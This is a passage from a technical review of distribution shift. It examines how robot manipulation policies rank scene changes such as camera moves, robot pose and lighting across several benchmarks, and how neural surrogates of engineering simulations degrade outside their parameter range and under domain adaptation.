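Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialised training methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the source data. No method was consistently better on both datasets dominated by diversity shift and datasets dominated by correlation shift. Three methods did better than ordinary training on the first kind and worse on the second, and two others did the reverse.

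This reversal is less solid than it sounds, because the comparison counts only whether a method's accuracy lies outside the standard error of ordinary training. A lead of 0.2 points on the hospital slides counts as much as one of 30 points on the coloured digits. On the more realistic datasets with correlation shift, no method beat ordinary training by a large margin.

Ye and colleagues warn against using the two sizes to rank shifts in advance, with larger shifts expected to be harder. They say the size of a shift indicates which methods are likely to do better than others, not how difficult the shift is in absolute terms.

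## Robot manipulation: which changes of scene break a learned policy

A robot arm that has learned to pick up a can from a kitchen counter may miss it after someone turns the camera or covers the counter with patterned paper. Several groups have made such changes one at a time, counted how often the robot still succeeded, and ranked the changes by difficulty. Moving the camera often ranks among the hardest changes, but the rankings differ on much of the rest.

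### How a robot learns from demonstrations

In imitation learning, people or scripted programs demonstrate a task many times, and a model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from camera images. The trained model, called a policy, receives an image, moves the arm a little, and repeats this until the task succeeds or time runs out. Researchers usually report the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Here the transfer loss is the drop in this rate.

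Small errors matter more in robot manipulation than in image classification because they accumulate. Suppose a task takes 20 actions and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A policy that gets each action right 99% of the time completes the task 82% of the time, but at 97% per action it completes the task 54% of the time. Real robots can recover from some mistakes, but a mistake can also move the arm into a position that no demonstration covered.

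A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and a written instruction, and is built on a network already trained on images and text. OpenVLA, for example, has about seven billion parameters and learned from more than 970,000 recorded robot movements. It divides each dimension of motion into 256 steps and predicts one step for each dimension, the way a language model predicts words. Developers hope that the earlier training will help the robot in unfamiliar scenes.

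### Changes to the image, the instruction and the motion

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) presents ★-Gen, which classifies changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", by what they alter for the policy. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. These kinds can combine, which gives seven categories.

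| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual | Someone moves the camera |
| Semantic | The instruction becomes "put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Visual and behavioural | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioural | The instruction becomes "put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | The plate has a new colour, and the instruction names it |
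| All three | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

Within these categories, Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 axes, such as viewpoint, object pose and rephrased instructions. They drew the axes from challenges in earlier work and grouped changes in ways people find easy to interpret, so another team could reasonably draw the boundaries elsewhere. They also found that earlier benchmarks covered quite different subsets of the axes. A ranking based on any of those benchmarks therefore leaves out changes that could be harder than any it includes.

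The categories do not correspond exactly to the statistical types of shift. The heavier carrot is a concept shift, because the same image now requires a firmer grip. A moved camera is harder to classify. An expert would move the arm exactly as before, which suggests a covariate shift, but the policy has only the image. If the camera turns, a carrot in the middle of the picture may lie 10 cm further to the left, so the right action for that picture may change too. A policy could correct for this if the image also shows the arm or the edge of the table, but its training did not require it to learn how. In the reinforcement-learning taxonomy, the moved camera would be a change in how the agent observes the state.

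### An ordering from a real robot

Earlier robot studies had found, for instance, that a new kitchen counter reduced performance more than unfamiliar objects nearby, but they had not separated the effect of the counter's appearance from that of its height. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) varied the factors separately and ranked them by difficulty. Their robot had to pick up whichever of six objects the instruction named. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, recorded with three tables in three locations. The robot's head camera had the same orientation in every demonstration.

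| Change | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.7% |
| New background | 36 | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 24 | 83.3% |
| New distractor objects | 36 | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 36 | 52.8% |
| New camera orientation | 24 | 45.8% |

The gap between the first three changes and the last two is unlikely to be due to chance. The order within each group is much less certain. One more failure under new lighting would have placed lighting behind the distractors, and two more successes with the turned camera would have placed the camera change ahead of the table texture.

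Different kinds of scene change have no common unit of size, which makes their effects hard to compare. Xie and colleagues partly avoided this problem for background and table by using the same patterned paper for both. Performance fell by 3 points when the paper covered the wall behind the workspace and by 39 points when it covered the table. The amount of paper in the picture may still have differed, and the table lies directly under the object the robot has to grasp.

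To test more factors, Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a simulation with 19 tasks and 11 adjustable factors, and used three of the tasks and seven of the factors. Changes to backgrounds, lighting and distractors were easier than changes to table textures and camera positions, both in the simulation and on the real robot. Xie and colleagues describe the ordering as consistent between the two, but the order within the easier group differed. New backgrounds were the easiest change for the real robot, but in the simulation they were harder than new lighting and distractors. They attribute this to the real demonstrations, which included many different backgrounds but less variety in lighting and distractors. The real robot's ranking therefore partly reflects how well the demonstrations covered each factor.

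Other results also suggest that training coverage matters. In the simulation, each training environment had its own combination of values for all the factors. The largest loss from any factor was about 40 points with five training environments, but every loss was below 10 points with 100, so the factors differed little in difficulty. On the real robot, a policy trained only on demonstrations from the test setting succeeded in 75.0% of attempts with new distractors. A second policy, trained on the same number of demonstrations but mostly from other tasks and places, succeeded in 44.4%. The two policies did about equally well under most other changes.

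### Seven factors and ten models

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs in simulation. The models had learned LIBERO, a standard set of 40 tabletop tasks on which most of them succeeded more than 85% of the time. The researchers then varied seven factors:

| Factor | What changed |
|---|---|
| Camera | The outside camera moved up to twice as far away, moved 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned by 2° to 10° |
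| Robot pose | The arm's joints started in other positions |
| Language | A language model reworded the instruction |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface |
| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion, as through textured glass |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target object |

The next table gives each model's unshifted success rate and its loss under shift in percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, appears in three versions: the standard one, one without the robot's wrist camera, and one trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

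| Model | Unshifted | Camera | Robot pose | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 75.4 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.4 | 59.9 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 78.5 | 51.6 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 43.9 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 97.6% | 39.7 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 24.4 |
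| π0 | 94.2% | 78.4 | 87.6 | 33.2 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 23.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 19.1 | 60.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 9.7 | 15.2 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 83.9 | 46.8 | 20.9 | 56.9 | 37.4 | 70.3 | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 78.8 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 90.9 | 44.9 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 15.2 | 69.9 | 60.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 39.2 | 60.8 | 17.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 21.0 |

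Changing the camera did the most harm to five of the ten models, and changing the robot's starting pose did the most harm to the other five. On average, these two changes lowered scores by 62 and 60 points, while changing the background lowered them the least, by 23. The ranking of the other factors varied more between models. Noise did the least harm of all seven factors to π0-FAST but the second most to Nora, WorldVLA and UniVLA.

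The ten models are also not all independent evidence. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with further training by reinforcement learning, and the order of difficulty is exactly the same for both.

These results agree only partly with the real robot's. Camera changes were among the hardest in both studies. Changing the table texture lowered the real robot's score by 39 points, but in LIBERO-Plus table texture is part of the background factor, which lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than 5. Xie and colleagues did not test the arm's starting pose, because operators can usually keep it fixed, so their ordering omits the factor that was hardest for half of the models in LIBERO-Plus.

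### Small losses with different causes

New lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 11 points. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. When all cameras were black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the outside camera was black, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, so the wrist camera alone was often enough. Fei and colleagues argue that this close-up view changes little with the lighting and shows the gripper's position relative to the object. Consistent with this explanation, OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which rely entirely on the outside camera, lost 72, 57 and 50 points under new lighting.

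The comparison of OpenVLA-OFT with and without the wrist camera is more direct. Without the wrist camera, the loss from lighting changes rose from 11 to 27 points, and the loss from moving the camera rose from 37 to 79. The experimenters moved only the outside camera, which helps explain the larger camera loss, since the policy with a wrist camera still had one familiar view and the other policy had none.

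Rewording the instruction also reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only slightly, because the policy had learned to link each scene with a fixed movement and made little use of the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks, and clearly worse only on the group with the longest tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

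Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, found the same contrast between two policies on 28 simulated tasks. ACT is a small policy trained only on those tasks, and π0.5 is a large VLA, a successor to π0. With one robot arm, a paraphrased instruction lowered success by 0.3% for ACT and 19.2% for π0.5. Visual changes lowered success by an average of 28.6% for ACT and 7.7% for π0.5, so the two policies ranked the difficulty of these shifts in opposite orders. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. ACT would still score as more robust than π0.5 on a benchmark that counted only losses from rewording.

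### How well three of the rankings agree

The Spearman correlation measures the agreement between models. The next table ranks the seven losses for three of them, with 1 for the largest.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | WorldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pose | 59.9 (1) | 51.6 (2) | 48.9 (5) |
| Camera | 37.4 (2) | 78.5 (1) | 78.8 (1) |
| Noise | 20.4 (3) | 43.9 (3) | 66.9 (2) |
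| Layout | 20.0 (4) | 23.0 (5) | 39.7 (6) |
| Language | 15.6 (5) | 22.1 (6) | 34.9 (7) |
| Light | 11.3 (6) | 27.1 (4) | 49.7 (4) |
| Background | 4.7 (7) | 2.8 (7) | 64.6 (3) |

Between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the squared rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 4 and 0, which sum to 8. With seven items,

ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (7 × 48) = 0.86.

Between OpenVLA-OFT and WorldVLA, they are 16, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 16, which sum to 46, so

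ρ = 1 − 6 × 46 / (7 × 48) = 0.18.

The first correlation is unlikely to be luck, since only 60 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven items agree that well with a given one. The standard version's ranking would have predicted the order of losses quite accurately for the version without a wrist camera, but not their sizes, because the loss from camera changes more than doubled. The same ranking would have been nearly useless for WorldVLA, because it put the background last and WorldVLA lost 65 points with new textures.

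The wrist camera explains part of the disagreement. WorldVLA and the version without a wrist camera both see the scene only from outside, and their rankings have a correlation of 0.50. But changing the background severely hurt one of them and did not harm the other, so the models' other differences in architecture and training must matter as well.

Floor effects also distort such rankings. A model cannot lose more than its unshifted success rate, so once it fails almost every time, making the shift worse can add little to the measured loss. OpenVLA succeeded in 1.1% of attempts after camera changes, 4.1% after changes of robot pose and 4.4% after lighting changes. The order of these three results is weak evidence of which change is hardest, and milder versions might reveal clearer differences. Dividing each loss by the unshifted success rate makes different models easier to compare, but it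 doesn't remove the floor or change the order within a model.

The chosen size of each change matters at least as much. Fei and colleagues moved the camera by up to 75° around the scene, which is drastic by most standards, though they describe their changes as modest. In Factor World's narrowest setting, the camera moved by at most 2.5 cm along each axis, and the loss roughly doubled as Xie and colleagues widened the range to 7.5 cm. A benchmark with smaller camera movements and stronger coloured light could well have reversed the ranking of the two factors for some models.

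LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tests into five levels of difficulty, but only after running four chosen models on them. Level 1 contains the tests that all four models solved, and level 5 contains those that none solved. The four models' combined success rate must therefore fall from each level to the next. Only results from other models can show whether the ranking holds more generally.

### Adding one factor to the training data

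Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful simulated demonstrations. These included new camera positions, lighting, textures, noise, wording and extra objects, but not new starting poses for the arm. The camera positions differed by 5° from those in the test.

| Factor | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
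| Language | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |

The camera went from the second hardest factor to the third easiest, while the robot pose stayed the hardest by a wide margin. The physics of moving a camera had not changed, so a ranking that puts the camera among the hardest factors describes policies trained from a single viewpoint. Such a ranking is still useful, because many robot datasets come from a fixed camera.

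### Two changes at once

In a new kitchen, the light, the table and the camera position all change together. A ranking of single changes would be more useful if the hardest one determined the result. This is roughly what Xie and colleagues found. With a new table texture, their real robot succeeded in 52.8% of attempts. Adding a new background gave 55.6%, and adding new distractors gave 50.0%, differences that are well within chance. In Factor World, they tested all 21 pairs of seven factors and compared each pair with the harder of its two members:

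relative difference = (success under both − success under the harder one) / success under the harder one.

For 16 of the 21 pairs, this was between −6% and 6%. They concluded that researchers can study the factors one by one.

Fei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 15 pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts for each, and the robot always succeeded less often with both changes than with the harder one alone. It succeeded in 57.3% of attempts with a moved camera, 39.1% with a new starting pose and 19.1% with both, a difference of −51% by the formula above. The mildest combination, new light with a new background, gave −18%.

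The policy's success rate fell from 97.1% to 57.3% with the moved camera and to 39.1% with the new pose. If the two changes acted independently, the success rate with both would be about 23% (57.3% × 39.1% / 97.1%). The measured rate was somewhat lower, at 19%, so each change also made the other more harmful. Fei and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of the 15 pairs.

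Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. The Factor World policies were trained in several environments that varied all the factors together, while OpenVLA-OFT was not trained on such combinations. LIBERO-Plus also used larger camera movements. Neither study tested this explanation.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested robot policies on 20 simulated tasks while varying 14 factors of the scene. Changing a single factor typically lowered success by 30% to 50%, and changing all of them at once lowered it by at least 75% for each policy the team had trained. With all the changes, the success rate of one policy, PerAct, fell by 28.1 percentage points to 6.4%. Training PerAct under the same changes raised its success by 21.1 points, so about three quarters of the loss came from unfamiliar conditions. The rest probably reflects scenes that are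 harder for any policy.

### Policies that are indifferent to the camera

THE COLOSSEUM also contains the clearest exception to the rule that moving the camera is among the worst changes. Pumacay and colleagues compared two policies that work on flat images with two, PerAct and RVT, that first build a three-dimensional model of the scene. PerAct uses cameras that measure depth as well as colour and divides the workspace into a grid of small cubes. RVT combines the images into a cloud of points and draws new views of it from virtual cameras.

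Moving the cameras was among the most damaging changes for the policies that use flat images, but PerAct and RVT were robust to it. Both use a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which stays nearly the same when a camera moves if the software knows the camera's new position. Someone therefore has to recalibrate the camera after moving it, as Pumacay and colleagues did in their tests on a real robot.

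Distractors and changes in the colour of objects, tables and light hurt PerAct and RVT most. This nearly reverses the order Xie and colleagues found on a real robot, where lighting changes and distractors had mild effects and camera changes had the worst. Pumacay and colleagues point out that PerAct and RVT were not pretrained on real photographs, which might have taught them to cope with clutter.

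### Newer policies

Policies have improved since 2025, and two papers from 2026 show whether the order of difficulty changed too. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ABot-M0, a VLA with an extra network for scene geometry. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MCF-Proto, which predicts movements in a coordinate system that turns with the motion instead of one fixed to the room. The table compares both models' success rates on LIBERO-Plus with those of OpenVLA-OFT.

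| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) | MCF-Proto (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| Robot pose | 37.2% | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Layout | 77.1% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Language | 81.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Noise | 76.7% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Background | 92.4% | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Light | 85.8% | 94.9% | 98.3% |

The robot pose and the camera are still the two hardest factors. The ranking for OpenVLA-OFT correlates with the rankings for ABot-M0 (Spearman 0.86) and MCF-Proto (0.82). In this case, a ranking measured on one model carried over well to later models, even though the loss from a new robot pose shrank from 60 points to 36 and 32.

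MCF-Proto offers a geometric explanation for the two hard factors. A new viewpoint or starting pose changes how the image relates to the required movement, so the same intention can require quite different commands. Changes in light and texture do not affect that relation. The explanation is plausible, but MCF-Proto's gains over OpenVLA-OFT support it only in part. The largest gain, 29 points, was for the robot pose, as the explanation would predict, but the gain under new light (12.5 points) was slightly larger than the gain for the camera (10 points). Ma and colleagues are more cautious about such comparisons because the categories differ in difficulty and composition, so the gaps do not establish a cause.

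The agreement also comes from a single benchmark that changed the scene by fixed amounts. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used a realistic simulation to test policies that had learned from real robots. They varied the scene in two simple tasks, both about putting a banana in a bowl. The table shows the policies' success rates.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
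| Shadows | 100.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Dim light | 90.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Overexposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Background | 85.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95.0% | 55.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| Outside camera moved | 85.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

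In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues conclude that changes in lighting and texture do little harm and that the position of the wrist camera matters most. The first two columns of the table broadly support this, although moving objects within 30 cm harmed π0.5 almost as much as moving its wrist camera. The third column does not support it, because three of the four lighting changes left π0 with almost no successes, while in dim light it did better than under any other change. The table also lacks success rates for the unchanged scene, so readers cannot calculate how much each change reduced success.

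In RoboLab, moving the wrist camera did more harm than moving the outside camera. This fits well with LIBERO-Plus, where a wrist camera protected policies against movement of the outside one. Both results suggest that these policies depend mainly on the close-up view. RoboLab's comparison of the two cameras is fairer than most because both changes are displacements. However, Yang and colleagues measure the size of a displacement by adding metres to radians, so shifting a camera by 10 cm counts as much as turning it by about 6°.

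### Whether simulated losses predict real ones

Most of these rankings come from simulations because real trials are slow. Xie and colleagues needed 1,440 real trials to test a handful of factors. The rankings are useful to someone with a real robot only if performance drops in simulation resemble those on real robots.

Pumacay and colleagues built real versions of four of their tasks with 3D-printed objects. They trained one copy of PerAct in simulation and another on real demonstrations, then compared their success rates under matching changes. The coefficient of determination (R²), the share of variation in one set of results that a linear fit to the other explains, was 0.614 overall. It was lowest, at about 0.5, for camera pose, table texture and the colour of the handled object, and ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 for seven other factors.

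Each factor's R² compares results across tasks, so these values do not directly test a ranking of factors. A factor could have a high R² because the same tasks are difficult in simulation and on the real robot, yet still lower success much more on the real robot. The most striking individual results did agree, however. A new colour for the handled object lowered the real robot's success by 82.6%, and a new size raised it by 4.3%. Colour was also among the most harmful factors in simulation, and size among the least.

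Morgan and colleagues made a similar comparison for Colosseum V2, with five tasks, six changes plus the unchanged scene, and 20 real trials of each combination. R² was 0.49. The simulation predicted relative losses better. When they divided each success rate by the unshifted one, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. This is accurate enough to distinguish a change that halves success from one that has no effect, but not to rank changes with similar effects. The real trials used only ACT and did not include moving the camera. One of the six changes was deleting the instruction, which ACT barely uses.

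Four policies ranked in the same order in RoboLab as in RoboArena, a programme of tests on real robots, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1. But four policies is a small sample. More importantly, they were ranked by overall success, and that ranking would be the same whether lighting or the camera did the most damage to each policy.

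## Learned simulators tested outside their parameter range

Engineers can simulate how a metal slab deforms between two rolls instead of rolling a real one. The software, called a solver, divides the slab into a mesh of small cells and uses the equations of physics to compute the stress, strain and temperature in each. Comparing thousands of designs this way takes a long time. A neural surrogate is a network that learns from finished simulations to predict the solver's results directly. It takes the parameters of a new case, such as the slab's thickness and temperature, along with the positions of the mesh points, and returns the physical quantities at every point, called output fields.

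Surrogates are convenient for studying distribution shift because an experimenter can set every input exactly, whereas a new hospital may change the patients, the stain and the scanner at once, and nobody records everything that changed. A simulation's result depends only on its input parameters, and the equations stay the same when those parameters change, so moving to new parameter values is a covariate shift by construction. The solver can also compute the right answer for any target case, which makes the transfer loss easy to measure, although the simulations take time to run.

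### Four tasks and the parameters that experts chose

Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026), in *SIMSHIFT*, built datasets for four engineering tasks.

| Task | What the solver computes | Parameter that shifts | Full range | Time per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | Deformation, stress and temperature of a slab | Reduction in thickness | 1% to 15% | 25 seconds |
| Sheet forming | Bending of a metal sheet under a punch | Sheet thickness | 2 to 5 mm | 5 minutes |
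| Electric motor | Stress in a rotor spinning at its bursting speed | Diameter of a slot in the rotor | 100 to 125 mm | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Heatsink | Flow, temperature and pressure of air around cooling fins | Number of fins | 5 to 14 | 11 to 18 hours |

For each task, experts in the field suggested the dominant parameter, and Setinek and colleagues split its range into non-overlapping source and target parts. In one rolling split, the source covers reductions from 1% to 12.5%, and the target covers larger reductions, up to 15%. The split does not depend on slab thickness, which ranges from 50 to 200 mm.

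Shifting one parameter can still change others. The heatsink is always 80 mm wide, so going from 5 to 14 fins, each 3 mm thick, narrows the gaps from about 16 mm to about 3 mm. The motor designs came from a genetic algorithm, a search that recombines the most promising candidates, so rotors with a large slot may also differ from the rest in other dimensions. The rolling and forming datasets have less of this problem because their designers spread the samples evenly over all the parameters.

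### Checking the labels easy, medium and hard

Each task has three splits, labelled easy, medium and hard. Setinek and colleagues checked the choice of parameters and the labels in three ways.

They first trained networks on the full range of parameters and looked at how the internal representations clustered. In sheet forming, the representations clustered most clearly by sheet thickness, the parameter the experts had proposed. In hot rolling, they clustered by three of the four parameters, so the reduction was chosen based on the experts' knowledge. This check shows that a network distinguishes between values of the parameter, but it gives little indication of how quickly the error grows outside the training range.

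The second check was the proxy A-distance, which here measures how well a classifier distinguishes source from target simulations by their output fields.

| Split | Hot rolling | Sheet forming | Electric motor | Heatsink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.470 | 0.622 | 0.211 | 0.765 |
| Medium | 1.765 | 0.929 | 0.314 | 1.767 |
| Hard | 1.787 | 1.123 | 0.421 | 1.995 |

The distance increases with the label in all four tasks. Random labels would have a 1 in 1,296 chance of producing this pattern, so the experts and the designers of the splits knew in which direction the physics changes.

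However, these distances could not have been used to rank the splits in advance, because computing them requires the solver's results for the target, and anyone who has those results can measure the surrogate's error directly. The distance between the inputs could be computed in advance, but it is 2 for the easy, medium and hard splits alike, because source and target do not overlap and a single threshold on the thickness reduction separates them perfectly.

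Some difficulty levels also differ very little in distance. A distance d corresponds to a classifier error of ½(1 − d/2). In hot rolling, this is 13.3% for the easy split, 5.9% for the medium one and 5.3% for the hard one. On 1,000 test cases, the last two would differ by about six mistakes, which could easily be due to chance. Both distances are close to the maximum, so they can hardly show whether the hard split is slightly or much harder than the medium one.

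The labels also can't be compared across tasks, because "hard" only means harder than the other two splits of the same dataset. The hard motor split has a smaller distance than the easy split of any other task, and the easy rolling split has a larger distance than the hard forming split.

The third check matters most for a ranking of difficulty because it is the only one that directly compares the expert labels with a model's errors. It is a small test, covering only hot rolling and only PointNet, a fairly simple network that combines information about each mesh point with a summary of the whole mesh. PointNet's error rose from easy to medium to hard, matching the labels, but three levels would fall into that order by chance one time in six. For the other three tasks, the published errors all come from the medium split, so they can't be used to test the ranking.

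### Equal distances and unequal losses

The next table compares the tasks on their medium splits, using the errors of three architectures without adaptation. GraphSAGE passes information between neighbouring mesh points, and Transolver is a transformer designed for physical simulations. The errors are normalised so that 1 is about the spread of a typical field in the source data.

| Task | Distance | PointNet | GraphSAGE | Transolver |
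|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatsink | 1.767 | 0.428 → 0.490 | Not tested | 0.225 → 0.560 |
| Hot rolling | 1.765 | 0.035 → 0.305 | 0.025 → 0.262 | 0.027 → 0.940 |
| Sheet forming | 0.929 | 0.105 → 0.152 | 0.080 → 0.181 | 0.067 → 0.072 |
| Electric motor | 0.314 | 0.188 → 0.267 | 0.234 → 0.308 | 0.059 → 0.057 |

Setinek and colleagues conclude that larger distances go with larger gaps between source and target. This is roughly true of Transolver, whose losses were 0.913 on rolling, 0.335 on the heatsink and close to zero on the other two tasks. Across the four tasks, the Spearman correlation between distance and loss is 0.8 for Transolver but 0 for PointNet, which lost more on the motor (0.079) than on the heatsink (0.062), although the heatsink's distance is more than five times as large.

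Rolling and the heatsink have practically the same distance, yet PointNet lost more than four times as much on rolling as on the heatsink, and Transolver almost three times as much. PointNet's loss on the heatsink was small partly because it already performed poorly on the source. The normalised average also hides differences between variables. PointNet's errors in air velocity and temperature hardly changed between source and target, but its error in pressure rose from 187 to 1,294 pascals.

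Transolver had the smallest loss of the three architectures on forming and the largest on rolling. Its large loss on rolling could not have been predicted from its source error, which was almost as low as GraphSAGE's, but its target error was more than three times as high. An engineer who chose Transolver for its excellent results on forming and the motor would have been using the worst of the three architectures for rolling.

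Whether a model does worse on the target can depend on the error measure. In rolling, engineers are particularly interested in the plastic strain (permanent deformation) along a vertical line through the slab. PointNet's average relative error along this line fell from 17.4% on the source to 13.9% on the target, even though its normalised error over all fields rose almost ninefold. This is probably because the source contains slabs with very small reductions, where the strain is so small that even a small absolute error is a large percentage.

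Setinek and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which they shifted two rolling parameters together, the reduction and the slab's surface temperature. They report a larger gap for all architectures, but PointNet's loss without adaptation fell slightly, from 0.270 to 0.264. The loss without adaptation rose for GraphSAGE (from 0.237 to 0.250) and Transolver (from 0.913 to 1.024). The errors in individual fields changed more than the average. GraphSAGE's temperature error on the target rose from 3.9 to 14.0 degrees, which makes sense when the slab's temperature leaves the training range, while its deformation error fell from 4.6 to 3.6 mm. Shifting the second parameter thus mainly made temperature, the quantity it affects most directly, harder to predict.

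### What adaptation achieved

Engineers can try unsupervised domain adaptation because they know the parameters of the target cases even when they don't have the simulations. Setinek and colleagues tested four methods that make source and target features similar. DANN uses a discriminator, Deep CORAL matches the covariances of the features, CMD matches their means and higher moments, and DARE-GRAM matches the main directions and scales of a matrix computed from the features.

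The methods aligned the output of a small network that converts the parameters into eight numbers for the surrogate. Strong alignment can therefore discard information the surrogate needs, in this case the difference between a slab reduced by 10% and one reduced by 14%. The alignment weight matters a great deal, and the experiment tried seven weights from 0.1 down to 0.0000001, with four training runs each. Including the unadapted models, there were 1,508 runs.

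The main result is that the best combination of methods lowered the normalised error on the target for every architecture and task, but this measure is doubtful. On the heatsink, the normalised error of GINO, an architecture that maps the mesh onto a regular grid, fell by a quarter, from 0.564 to 0.422. Its velocity error stayed at 0.049 metres per second, its temperature error went from 14.7 to 14.5 degrees, and its pressure error went from 1,220 to 1,228 pascals. An average over three fields cannot fall by 25% when none of them changes by more than 2%. The normalised errors on the source data also fell by 16% to 26%, again with little change in physical units. The averages were probably computed differently for adapted and unadapted models.

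Errors in physical units are a better guide. The next table shows the target errors before and after adaptation for the combination Setinek and colleagues rated best in each task. The last column gives the relative error along the line engineers would check, in strain for rolling, stress for forming and the motor, and temperature for the heatsink.

| Task, model and method | Normalised average | One field in physical units | Engineering measure |
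|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, GraphSAGE, Deep CORAL | 0.262 → 0.199 | Stress: 15.7 → 13.6 MPa | 11.6% → 10.1% |
| Forming, Transolver, Deep CORAL | 0.072 → 0.055 | Stress: 6.9 → 6.3 MPa | 3.1% → 13.2% |
| Motor, Transolver, Deep CORAL | 0.057 → 0.043 | Stress: 2.50 → 2.37 MPa | 4.4% → 4.0% |
| Heatsink, PointNet, DANN | 0.490 → 0.365 | Temperature: 12.9 → 14.2 K | 2.4% → 3.0% |

The normalised average fell by about a quarter in all four rows, but the stress errors fell by only 5% to 14%, and the heatsink's temperature error rose. The DANN reduced PointNet's pressure error by 28%, but this is of limited use to a heatsink designer, for whom temperature is the most important field.

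The two kinds of measure conflict most sharply for forming. After adaptation, the overall error fell for all three architectures, but the relative stress error along the line rose fourfold for Transolver and GraphSAGE and more than doubled for PointNet. This increase may overstate the problem, because the measure divides by the true stress, which can be close to zero. On the source data, it averaged more than 1,300% both before and after adaptation. Still, the engineering measure gives no reason to prefer the adapted models.

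### Choosing the strength of alignment without target labels

Without target labels, the simplest way to choose the weight of the alignment is to keep the model with the lowest source error. Two further options, importance-weighted validation and deep embedded validation, estimate the target error from the source data:

target error = E_S[β(x) × error at x], where β(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

The formula gives a larger weight, β, to source examples that resemble the target. It requires every kind of target input to occur in the source, and in these datasets none does. The correct β is therefore 0 for every source example, which would make the estimated error 0 for any model. In practice, software estimates β from a limited sample and gets small positive values, so it can still give more weight to the slabs nearest the boundary, but the formula's guarantee no longer applies.

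The next table shows GraphSAGE's normalised target error on rolling for each way of choosing the weight.

| Method | Deep embedded validation | Importance-weighted validation | Lowest source error | Lowest target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.885 | 0.509 | 0.555 | 0.195 |
| CMD | 1.934 | 0.294 | 1.031 | 0.209 |
| DARE-GRAM | 1.189 | 0.224 | 0.304 | 0.209 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.214 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.197 |

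The four methods are almost equally good with access to the target labels, but without it the same method can be nine times worse, and far worse than the unadapted model, which has an error of 0.262. All 16 combinations had source errors of 0.020 or 0.021, so an engineer could not have detected the failures from the source results.

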